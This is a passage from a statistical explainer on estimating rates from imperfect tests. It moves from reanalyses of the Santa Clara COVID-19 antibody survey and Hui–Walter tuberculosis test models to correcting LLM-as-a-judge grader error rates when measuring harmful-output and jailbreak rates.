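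Eight days after the preprint appeared, Bennett and Steyvers (2020), in *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, concluded that the preprint's method overestimated the infection rate. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) published the fullest reanalysis in July, in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. They treated prevalence, sensitivity and specificity as unknowns between 0 and 1 and worked out which combinations fitted the counts. This rules out negative estimates and includes the uncertainty about specificity in the result. Their 95% interval for prevalence was 0% to 1.8%.

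By then, Bendavid and colleagues had collected more evidence on the test, eventually from 14 assessments of specificity and four of sensitivity. The pooled specificity was still 99.5%, but its interval had narrowed to between 99.2% and 99.7%. The published paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), gives two estimates, one for the people tested and one weighted to the county:

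| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original preprint, weighted, pooled test data | 2.75% | 2.01% to 3.49% |
| Raw counts, Lang–Reiczigel interval | 1.2% | 0% to 2.1% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, specificity varying between studies | 1.6% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Published paper, unweighted | 1.2% | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Published paper, weighted | 2.8% | 1.3% to 4.2% |

Gelman and Carpenter point out that the test's specificity was not the same everywhere, so the extra data did not settle the matter. They cite an analysis by the statistician Will Fithian, who found more variation between the studies than a constant specificity would produce. A laboratory's own specificity can differ from the pooled average, so pooling thousands of samples makes the interval too narrow. Gelman and Carpenter instead let each study have its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution. The result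 depended on how much variation they allowed. With a loose limit, the interval reached 16%, because three studies of sensitivity were too few to rule out a very insensitive test. With a tighter limit, which they considered realistic, the interval was 0.1% to 2.1%.

The county had already confirmed 956 infections, so the lower ends of these intervals mean only that the survey added little to what was known. Gelman and Carpenter accept that the original estimate was also consistent with the data. Other samples taken in the San Francisco Bay Area that month give some reason to favour a low figure. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in 0.26% of 387 hospital patients admitted for non-respiratory conditions and in 0.1% of 1,000 blood donors, though neither group was a random sample of the population.

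The revised survey used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Two of the survey's authors, Bendavid and Ioannidis, later worked on better intervals for cases where prevalence is low and the test's error rates are uncertain. In the abstract of their 2023 paper with two other researchers, listed by Stanford Health Care, they warn that conventional bootstrap methods may not be valid in such cases.

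### The same correction for a grader

A grader's specificity matters in the same way. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90, and consider one evaluation in which it flags 18% of responses and another in which it flags 1.2%:

| Flag rate | Assumed specificity | Estimated harmful-output rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 0.950 | 15.3% |
| 18% | 0.945 | 14.8% |
| 1.2% | 0.990 | 0.2% |
| 1.2% | 0.985 | −0.3% |

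In both evaluations, the assumed specificity drops by half a percentage point, to 0.985. This barely changes the conclusion when the grader flags 18% of responses. But when it flags only 1.2%, the estimate goes from about one harmful response in 450 to an impossible negative number, because a grader with that specificity should flag 1.5% of responses even if none are harmful.

A negative estimate can arise by chance. If the target model never produced anything harmful, roughly half of all estimates would be below zero. It can also mean that the assumed specificity is wrong for these responses, and Edwards and colleagues advise excluding error rates that are incompatible with the observed positive rate. Reporting zero instead of a negative number is reasonable for a single model, but averaging many estimates adjusted this way would exaggerate the rate, because only errors in one direction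 have been removed.

### Telling one in a thousand from zero

Harmful responses from a deployed system may be much rarer than 1%. Suppose the true rate is one in a thousand, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. It has graded so many responses that the flag rate is known almost exactly. The remaining uncertainty is nearly all about specificity, and for the 95% interval to exclude zero, 1.96 standard errors must be smaller than θ. This requires

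m₀ > 1.96² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(J·θ)²

or about 48,000 known-harmless responses. Even then, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time, because the estimate itself varies. An 80% chance of excluding zero takes about 98,000. With a specificity of 0.999 the requirement falls to roughly 4,700 for an even chance, although the normal approximation behind the formula is crude when the grader makes only about five errors.

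People would have to read those 48,000 responses to know they were harmless, since a random 48,000 would contain about 48 harmful ones. But if people can recognise harm reliably, they could get the same precision without the grader by reading about 3,800 randomly chosen responses and counting the harmful ones.

Graders rarely make mistakes on plain refusals, so using only these as known negatives would give a specificity that is too high for an evaluation that also contains borderline material. An evaluator could easily collect thousands of plain refusals, much as the Stanford team could use blood drawn before the pandemic.

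### Testing the flagged cases again

A second, stricter test of the flagged responses needs far fewer labels. In a million responses with a true rate of one in a thousand, the grader above flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful responses and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 8% of the flagged responses are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all responses, so a modest error rate in the second test distorts the estimate much less.

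If people read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged responses, they should find about 83 harmful ones. The estimated share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful would then be 0.09%, with an interval from 0.07% to 0.11%. A thousand labels are enough to exclude zero because the evaluator can measure false flags directly instead of inferring their number from a specificity measured elsewhere. The estimate is a lower bound on the rate of harmful responses because it leaves out harm that the grader missed.

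Another automated grader could do the second round. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would again flag 810 of the harmful responses and about 100 of the harmless ones, raising the precision from 8% to 89%. The jailbreak audit suggests that similar graders are unlikely to achieve this, since the four it tested were barely better than chance on responses that another grader had flagged. The second test has to fail for different reasons than the first, as a careful human reader or an actual trial of the instructions might.

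Gelman and Carpenter suggest retesting positives in antibody surveys too. In Santa Clara County, this would have required only 50 more tests. If a highly specific test of a different kind had confirmed 33 of the 50, the false-positive explanation would have been much harder to defend.

### Intervals and labels for language-model graders

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen estimator and the Lang–Reiczigel interval to language models used as graders. Its examples count correct answers rather than harmful ones, but the algebra is the same. The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, then combines them in the formula with the flag rate from the full evaluation.

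They simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 1,000 responses for the evaluation and 200 for calibration. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates, the corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw flag rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

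They also give a rule for dividing the calibration labels between the two kinds of response. In the notation for harm, it is

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √κ × m₁, where κ = (1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)

Labels should go mainly to whichever kind of response, harmful or harmless, is more common, and to whichever kind the grader gets wrong more often. With p = 0.18, Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95, the rule gives a ratio of 3.2 harmless responses to each harmful one, so 500 labels would cover about 382 harmless and 118 harmful responses. With p = 0.012, Sp = 0.99 and Se unchanged, the ratio is 26 to 1.

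The rule uses the flag rate in place of the unknown true rate, and the flag rate is a poor substitute when most flags are false. In the 1.2% example, minimising the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 147 to 1, but this makes little practical difference. With 1,000 labels, either split puts more than 960 on harmless responses. The two variances differ by less than 3%, whereas an equal split would nearly double the variance.

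Evaluators can't follow the rule exactly, because they don't know which responses are harmless until someone has labelled them. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten responses of each kind, to estimate the grader's errors. That is too few when harm is rare, because a grader with a specificity of 0.99 would make no mistakes on ten harmless responses about 90% of the time. Evaluators would then learn very little about the grader's false positive rate, which is the error rate that matters most in this case.

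The method assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in the calibration set and the evaluation, which may not hold if the two sets of responses come from different models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that an alternative called prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates when the calibration set is a random sample of the evaluation.

Lee and colleagues also asked when the grader is worth using. With a fixed number of human labels, an evaluator can either calibrate a grader or estimate the rate from the labels alone. If the grader is equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses, and the calibration set is a large random sample, their formula gives the range of true rates in which the calibrated grader gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone. The range is 17% to 83% for a grader that is 90% accurate and 6% to 94% for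 one that is 95% accurate. Even at 99% accuracy, it starts at about 1%.

Seven language models were tested as graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone at any true rate, although stronger graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. With GPT-4.1-mini as the grader, the corrected intervals for six models on Chatbot Arena contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but their widths averaged 18 to 27 percentage points.

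## Reusing a grader's error rates for another model: a test with known answers

Calibrating a grader can take hundreds of human labels, and a new model may arrive before the last one's labels are finished. An evaluator who has measured a grader's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) on one model may therefore want to reuse them to correct every later model's flag rate. Lee and colleagues' use of the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this only if the grader's verdict depends on whether a response is really harmful and not on which model wrote it. Se and Sp then stay the same across models, while θ can change.

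Reusing a grader's error rates works well when the condition holds. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which the calibration set and the evaluation differed only in their true rates. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points, while an alternative method that calibrates continuous scores was off by as much as 14 points.

### An exam with an answer key

The condition is hard to check for harmful content because the evaluator doesn't know which outputs are truly harmful. James Fiedler checked it in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* using exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 1,290 of its mathematics questions and 717 of its biology questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers. They read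 the question and the reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer.

The graders were looking for correct answers rather than harmful ones. Sensitivity is therefore the share of correct answers that they accepted, and specificity the share of wrong answers that they rejected. Youden's J varied a great deal:

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 |
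| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 4 also accepted 75% of Gemma 3's, so the low rate is probably due to how Gemma 3 wrote its answers. Gemma 3 may have reached the right letter through thin or faulty reasoning. The graders were instructed to reject such answers, even though the key counts them as correct.

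Fiedler then imitated an evaluator who reuses error rates. Qwen played the established model with labelled answers, and Gemma 3 the newcomer with none. A third of the questions served for calibration and the rest for the test. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures:

| Subject and grader | True gap | Raw verdicts | Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | Each corrected with its own |
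| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but the raw verdicts put it behind. Correcting them with borrowed error rates put it much further behind, with intervals far from zero. Measuring J on both models would have given a warning, because the intervals for the difference in J exclude zero. In mathematics those intervals include zero, yet the borrowed error rates still produced a clear difference between two nearly equal models.

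A grader can measure the gap between two models correctly even when it is wrong about each model's accuracy. On law questions, both models were about 70% accurate according to Mistral Large's raw verdicts, but their true accuracies were 33% and 31%. The estimated gap was still almost exactly right because the two errors cancelled.

### Why dividing by J magnifies the mismatch

Suppose the evaluator measured Se and Sp on an old model, and the grader's rates on the new model are really Se′ and Sp′. The new model's flag rate is θ·Se′ + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp′). The old error rates give the right answer only if the flag rate is θ·Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves the part of the flag rate that the correction misreads, which it then divides by the old J:

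error = [θ(Se′ − Se) − (1 − θ)(Sp′ − Sp)]/J

With Mistral Large as the grader in biology, sensitivity was 0.242 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen, and specificity was 0.047 lower. J on Qwen was 0.382, and θ, Gemma 3's true accuracy, was 0.766. The formula therefore gives an error of −46 points. The actual error was −52 points, because the estimate was 24% and Gemma 3 scored 77%. Sampling noise can account for the difference between the two errors.

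If a grader has the same error rates on two models, the models' flag rates differ by J times the difference in their true rates. Any method that recovers the true difference from flag rates has to undo that shrinkage by dividing by J, which also enlarges any part of the difference caused by the grader's error rates differing between the models.

As in the antibody survey, specificity matters most when the true rate is low. Suppose 2% of the new model's responses are harmful and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 on both models, but its specificity is 0.98 on the old model and 0.96 on the new one. Correcting with the old model's error rates gives an estimate of 4.2%, more than twice the true rate.

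Comparing J between models can miss differences in the grader's error rates. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two equally harmful systems with flag rates of 0.60 and 0.46, J is 0.60 for both. An evaluator who corrected the second system's flag rate with the first system's error rates, including its specificity of 0.70, would get (0.46 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or 0.27, instead of the true 0.5. Sensitivity and specificity need separate comparisons, because a gain in one can offset a loss in the other and leave J unchanged.

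Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case from a jailbreak study, in which both graders often mistook a characteristic safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. To spot this, readers would need the grader's accuracy for each target model, which few jailbreak studies report.

### Newer graders and successive versions

Fiedler's target models were small, and stronger graders might have error rates that vary less between models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this on coding agents, which are language models that edit software by themselves. Thirty-five agents tried to fix the same 250 real software faults, and a fix counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. Three graders, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, read each fault report and proposed fix.

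All three graders failed the test of even-handedness, because even among fixes for the same fault with the same test result, acceptance depended on which agent had written the fix. The graders also accepted more failed fixes from the more capable agents, perhaps because their failures look more like successes. Across 20 pairs of related versions, estimates of the change in success rate from the raw verdicts were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points.

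Uneven grading explains only part of the increase. Some old versions had a J so close to zero that dividing by it would also have magnified ordinary sampling noise. But an evaluator who reuses error rates faces both problems.

The closest equivalent in safety testing is dangerous instructions that look workable but aren't. Error rates measured on an older, clumsier model would probably overstate how well the grader rejects such instructions from a newer one. Rerunning the grader on a fixed set of old labelled responses wouldn't reveal this because, as Li points out, that check detects changes in the grader but not new mistakes caused by a new model's text.

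### Labelling a sample from each model

The safer course is to label some of each model's own responses. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses these labels to measure how far the grader's flag rate is from the truth, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In the formula, p is the flag rate in the full evaluation, p_c the flag rate in the calibration set, and h_c the share of the calibration set that people call harmful:

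θ = p − (p_c − h_c)

If the grader flags 18% of all responses and 19% of the calibration set, and people find that 11% of the calibration set is harmful, the grader over-flags by eight points, so the estimate is 18% minus eight points, or 10%. This works for any pattern of grader errors, but the calibration set has to be a random sample of the responses under evaluation. Rogan–Gladen, by contrast, lets an evaluator deliberately collect extra harmful responses to measure sensitivity, as long as they are typical of the harmful responses in the evaluation.

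A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight, λ:

θ = h_c + λ(p − p_c)

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses the human labels alone. If the full evaluation is much larger than the calibration set, the most precise estimate comes from setting λ to about θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)]. For a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and a true rate of 10%, that is 0.49. With 500 random labels and a very large number of graded responses, the standard errors are:

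| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on the same model | 1.68 |
| Plain PPI | 1.37 |
| Human labels alone | 1.34 |
| PPI++ | 1.05 |

Plain PPI beats Rogan–Gladen here, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that it always does in large samples. But only weighted PPI beats using the human labels alone.

Borrowed labels are dangerous because of the weight, λ, that they require. Fiedler proves that PPI++ can use another model's calibration set only if λ equals 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen formula. This λ grows without limit as the grader gets worse. With the model's own labels, the best λ instead shrinks towards zero, so a useless grader does little harm.

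On the biology questions, PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the borrowed correction, split between the two models. It put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points with Mistral Large as grader and by 13.7 with Gemma 4 as grader. Both estimates have the right model ahead but overstate the true gap of 4.8 points, which falls just below the interval for Mistral Large (5.9 to 23.7). Both used the same random division of 717 questions, so an unlucky draw is the most likely explanation.

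### Limiting the grader's error rates to a plausible range

PPI ignores anything the evaluator knows about the grader's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses that knowledge in *constrained maximum likelihood*. This method finds the values of θ, Se and Sp that make the observed counts most probable, with Se and Sp restricted to plausible values.

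A labelled response can be harmful and flagged, harmful and passed, harmless and flagged, or harmless and passed. Call the four counts a, b, c and d. Among the responses that only the grader has read, F are flagged and G are passed. The quantity to maximise is

a·log(θ·Se) + b·log(θ(1 − Se)) + c·log((1 − θ)(1 − Sp)) + d·log((1 − θ)Sp) + F·log(p) + G·log(1 − p)

where p is the flag rate implied by the three unknowns. Without limits on Se and Sp, this is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues add limits taken from the same labelled responses, using the range that contains each error rate with 75% probability. If the grader caught 45 of 50 harmful responses, for example, its sensitivity would have to lie between roughly 0.83 and 0.93.

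The researchers tested the method on SafeRLHF, a public set of model responses with human safety labels. The target was Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and the main grader was Llama 3.3 70B. The limits reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. The reduction exceeded 30% when labels were scarce and the researchers also analysed the responses in three groups by the grader's confidence. About 10% more labels would give the same 9% reduction, so the grouping matters more than the limits.

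Limits that exclude the true error rates introduce a bias that more data won't remove. The theory also treats the limits as fixed in advance, but in practice they come from the same labels as the estimate. An evaluator could instead take them from an older model, a milder form of reuse, but the bias would then depend on how much the grader's error rates had changed.

### Certifying that a rate is below a threshold

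A release decision may require only that the harmful-output rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. They calculate the flag rate that the grader would produce at that limit, then set the highest passing flag rate below it to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about Se and Sp. They aim to certify an unsafe model no more than 5% of the time.

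If the limit is 5% and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the grader would flag 9.25% of responses from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 graded responses and 500 labelled ones, 25 of them harmful, the pass mark falls to a flag rate of about 7.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of around 3.0%. If the evaluator knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, a true rate of 4.4% would be low enough to pass.

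Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap", and it explains much of the appeal of borrowed error rates, which let an evaluator act as if Se and Sp were known. The grader doesn't help in this example, since a test using only the 500 human labels would pass a model with an observed rate of about 3.4%. In experiments on SafeRLHF, again with Alpaca-7B as the target, the new test kept false certifications near 5%, but tests based on PPI usually certified more of the safe models. Feng and colleagues' approach has the advantage of showing which of the grader's errors is limiting the result.

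The methods ask for different things:

| Method | What it assumes about the grader | Which labels it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogan–Gladen with borrowed error rates | Same Se and Sp on both models | None from the new model |
| Rogan–Gladen with the model's own error rates | Same Se and Sp in calibration and evaluation | Typical harmful and harmless responses, in any proportion |
| PPI and PPI++ | Nothing | A random sample from the new model |
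| Constrained maximum likelihood | Se and Sp lie within the chosen limits | A random sample from the new model |
| *Noisy but Valid* test | Se and Sp estimated with roughly normal errors | A random sample from the new model |

### How many labels a grader can save

If every model needs its own labels, the grader is useful to the extent that it reduces how many are needed. At best, these methods multiply the effective number of labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this factor can't exceed two if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. In that case, the evaluator needs at least half as many labels as it would without the grader, however many responses the grader reads.

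The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are harmless and the grader is right 90% of the time. The most useful grader with that accuracy flags every harmful response and an equal number of harmless ones. Only half of the flagged responses are harmful, so people still have to check each one. The factor is 1.8, so 500 labels are as useful as 900 would be without the grader. The grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 is also right 90% of the time, but its factor is only 1.64.

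If a model is harmless 99% of the time, a grader must be more than 99% accurate for the limit not to apply. New models are the hardest case, because there may be no grader clearly better than the model under test. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were even smaller than the theory permits.

Comparing two versions of a model can be even harder. They tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so only a few tasks reveal a difference between them. When Li labelled both versions' results on 80 tasks, adding the grader's verdicts narrowed the interval by 5%, about as much as labelling nine more tasks would have.

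### When the trusted labels are doubtful

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) lists this as a limitation, because expert labels can be noisy. If they are, PPI still gives an unbiased estimate of the share of responses these labellers would call harmful, but that share can differ from the share that are harmful. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful, and the labellers catch 95% of them but also call 1% of the harmless responses harmful. The estimate will settle at about 1.9%, and collecting more labels will narrow the interval around that figure without moving it closer to 1%.

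Errors in the labels also distort the grader's measured error rates. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the labellers will look more accurate than it is, and one that judges those cases correctly will be marked wrong. Feng and colleagues caution that their test certifies a model only relative to the labels supplied, and that any bias in those labels carries over. For subjective tasks such as judging safety, they suggest that future methods may have to treat the true status as unobserved.

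*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) presents a method that combines several imperfect measurements of each item without any trusted labels. The method requires *conditional independence*, meaning that among items with the same true status and the same observed features, such as apparent difficulty, one measurement's error must not help predict another's. The paper recommends using trusted labels when this assumption is in doubt and such labels are available.

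## Two tuberculosis tests in two populations: estimating error rates without a reference

Researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without a reference standard if they give both tests to two populations with different rates of the disease. Hui and Walter (1980) developed this method for medical tests in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. It would suit an evaluator who has two graders and no trusted labels, but it depends on conditional independence and two further assumptions that may not hold for graders.

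### The two skin tests

Hui and Walter compared the Mantoux test for tuberculosis, then the standard, with the newer Tine test. Both are skin tests on the arm, and the result is positive if a hard swelling above a set size is present after 48 hours. One set of results came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium:

| Mantoux | Tine | School district | Sanatorium |
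| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | 14 | 887 |
| Positive | Negative | 4 | 31 |
| Negative | Positive | 9 | 37 |
| Negative | Negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | | 555 | 1,322 |

The table doesn't show anyone's true disease status. From these counts alone, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the people in the school district and 71.7% of those in the sanatorium had the disease. They estimated that the Mantoux test had a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3%, and that the Tine test had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 98.4%. The standard errors were all below 1.5 percentage points.

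Earlier researchers had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, which allowed a partial check of the model's results. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of these patients and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. This is encouraging, but the check is limited because it doesn't cover specificity. The 362 patients also came from the same earlier study as the sanatorium data, so they were probably among the 1,322.

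### How the counts give the error rates

The flag-rate equation applies to each test in each population, so the share of positive results is (1 − Sp) + J·θ. If a test has the same error rates in both populations, subtracting one share from the other removes 1 − Sp and leaves J times the difference in prevalence. The two shares differ by 66.2 percentage points for the Mantoux test and 65.7 for the Tine test. Multiplying these two differences gives 0.435, which equals J₁·J₂·(θ₂ − θ₁)².

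The rest of the information is in how often the tests agree. If their errors are independent, the share of people positive on both tests exceeds the product of the two separate shares by J₁·J₂·θ(1 − θ). This excess is 0.0239 in the school district and 0.1856 in the sanatorium. Dividing each by 0.435 cancels J₁ and J₂:

r = θ(1 − θ)/(θ₂ − θ₁)²

The result is r₁ = 0.055 for the school district and r₂ = 0.426 for the sanatorium. These are two equations in two unknowns, and their solution is

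θ₂ − θ₁ = 1/√[1 + (r₂ − r₁)² + 2(r₁ + r₂)] = 0.690

θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 − (r₂ − r₁)(θ₂ − θ₁) = 0.744

So θ₁ is 2.7% and θ₂ is 71.7%. The Mantoux test's J is 0.662/0.690, or 0.96, and its sensitivity and specificity follow from the flag-rate equation.

Taking the negative square root gives a mirror-image solution, in which 97.3% of the people in the school district are ill and both tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter rule it out by requiring J to be positive. This is a weak condition that even a poor grader can meet. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), which fits a latent class model to one grader's repeated verdicts, describes a small language model that accepted 79% of wrong answers and still had a positive J.

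### Counting frequencies and unknowns

Each population has four possible combinations of results. Their shares add up to one, so three are free to vary, which makes six for two populations. There are also six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. In general, K tests in S populations give S(2^K − 1) free frequencies and 2K + S unknowns, provided that each test's error rates are the same everywhere:

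| Tests | Populations | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

The calculation requires both enough frequencies and populations with clearly different prevalences. If the prevalences are equal, it divides by zero, and if they are close, sampling noise makes the estimates unreliable. When there are as many independent frequencies as unknowns, the model can usually reproduce the data exactly even if its assumptions are false, so a perfect fit is not evidence that they are true.

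Three tests are enough in a single population. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the example of three doctors who each read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men working in asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had thickening in the lining of the lungs, compared with 4.5% by majority vote. The doctors' estimated sensitivities were 77%, 64% and 75%, but with standard errors of 11 to 17 points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition. The second doctor may have been the worst, but Walter and Irwig point out that the results would also fit if the other two tended to make the same mistakes.

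Dawid and Skene had published a similar method for human raters in 1979, and applied it to five anaesthetists' judgments of the same patients' fitness for surgery. Their algorithm starts with a guess about each patient, such as the majority opinion. It uses these guesses to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each patient is fit, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Researchers often use it to combine verdicts from several language models, because it gives a verdict on each item as well as the overall rates.

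### The assumptions applied to graders

Suppose an evaluator sends a target model a set of harmful requests as written, then sends the same requests disguised by a jailbreak. Two graders read all the responses. The Hui–Walter method requires that the true rate of harmful responses differ between direct and disguised requests, that each grader's sensitivity and specificity be the same for both, and that the graders' errors be independent given whether a response is actually harmful.

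The true rates will usually differ, because jailbreaks make refusals less common, but the grader's error rates are much less likely to be equal. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for South-East Asian languages and cultures, found that the best safety classifier it tested was more likely to call a response harmful when the request looked harmful, whether or not the response was harmful. The classifier was also notably weak on harmful responses to safe-looking requests. Such a grader would have a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity on direct requests than on disguised ones. Hiding the request from the grader would remove this cue, but, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, attacks also distort the responses.

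Splitting the requests by topic could also fail, because graders' error rates can differ between topics. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a system of three automated graders missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks that people had identified, but only 11.4% of the cybersecurity ones.

Even a smaller gap distorts the estimates. Suppose the true rates are 10% for direct requests and 60% for disguised ones. Both graders have a specificity of 0.90 on both kinds of request, but their sensitivity is 0.90 on direct requests and 0.75 on disguised ones. If their errors are independent, the method estimates the rates at 15.8% and 62.8%, and the sensitivity at 0.74, which is lower than either true value.

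Medical tests have the same weakness. In *Comparison of the tine and Mantoux tuberculin tests*, Lunn and Johnson (1978) gave both of Hui and Walter's tests to 307 people in Britain. The Mantoux test was positive in 59% of them, while the Tine test was positive in 3.9% and doubtful in another 15.5%. If Hui and Walter's error rates had applied, the two percentages of positives would have been almost the same. Differences in how people read the swellings may explain part of the gap, but an evaluator would face the same problem if a grader's threshold for harm shifted between two kinds of request.

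With a third grader, one population is enough, so error rates no longer need to be equal across populations. The graders' errors must still be independent. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, though their own example used two skin tests. Independence is even less plausible for two language models reading the same response.

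Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, explain why several medical tests can be wrong about the same patient. Some tests share a mechanism, and severe infections are easier for every test to detect, so mild ones produce several false negatives at once. In people without the target infection, a different parasite may cause several false positives. Graders could easily make shared errors too. Most would catch a blatantly harmful response and miss a subtle one, and all of them could wrongly flag a harmless chemistry lesson full of alarming words.

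### Two graders that always agree

If two graders err independently, the probability that both flag a harmful response is the product of their sensitivities. Dependence adds a covariance:

P(both flag | harmful) = Se₁·Se₂ + c₁

The covariance c₁ can't exceed the smaller sensitivity minus the product of the two sensitivities. If both sensitivities are 0.7, the product is 0.49 and the limit is 0.21. At that limit, the graders flag exactly the same harmful responses. The covariance c₀ is the equivalent for harmless responses. If both specificities are 0.9, both graders wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses when their errors are independent and 10% when they always agree.

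Suppose these two graders always agree, and the true rates are again 10% and 60%. The flag rates are 0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 16% for direct requests and 0.60 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 46% for disguised ones. The four frequencies for direct requests are 16%, 0, 0 and 84%, where the zeros are the two kinds of disagreement. Under a model that assumes independence, this pattern is possible only if neither grader ever makes a mistake or, in the mirror image, if both are always wrong. Setting the mirror image aside, the model returns the raw flag rates, 16% and 46%, as its estimates of the true rates.

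Partial dependence causes a milder version of the same error. The table shows what the method estimates when the errors have the same correlation on harmful and harmless responses:

| Correlation of errors | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the true values) | 10.0% | 60.0% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 55.8% | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 14.6% | 51.2% | 0.86 | 0.96 |
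| 1 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model fits the frequencies exactly in every row, so the evaluator can't tell from the fit that the estimates are wrong. In each case the graders appear more accurate than they are, and the jailbreak appears to add less harm than it does.

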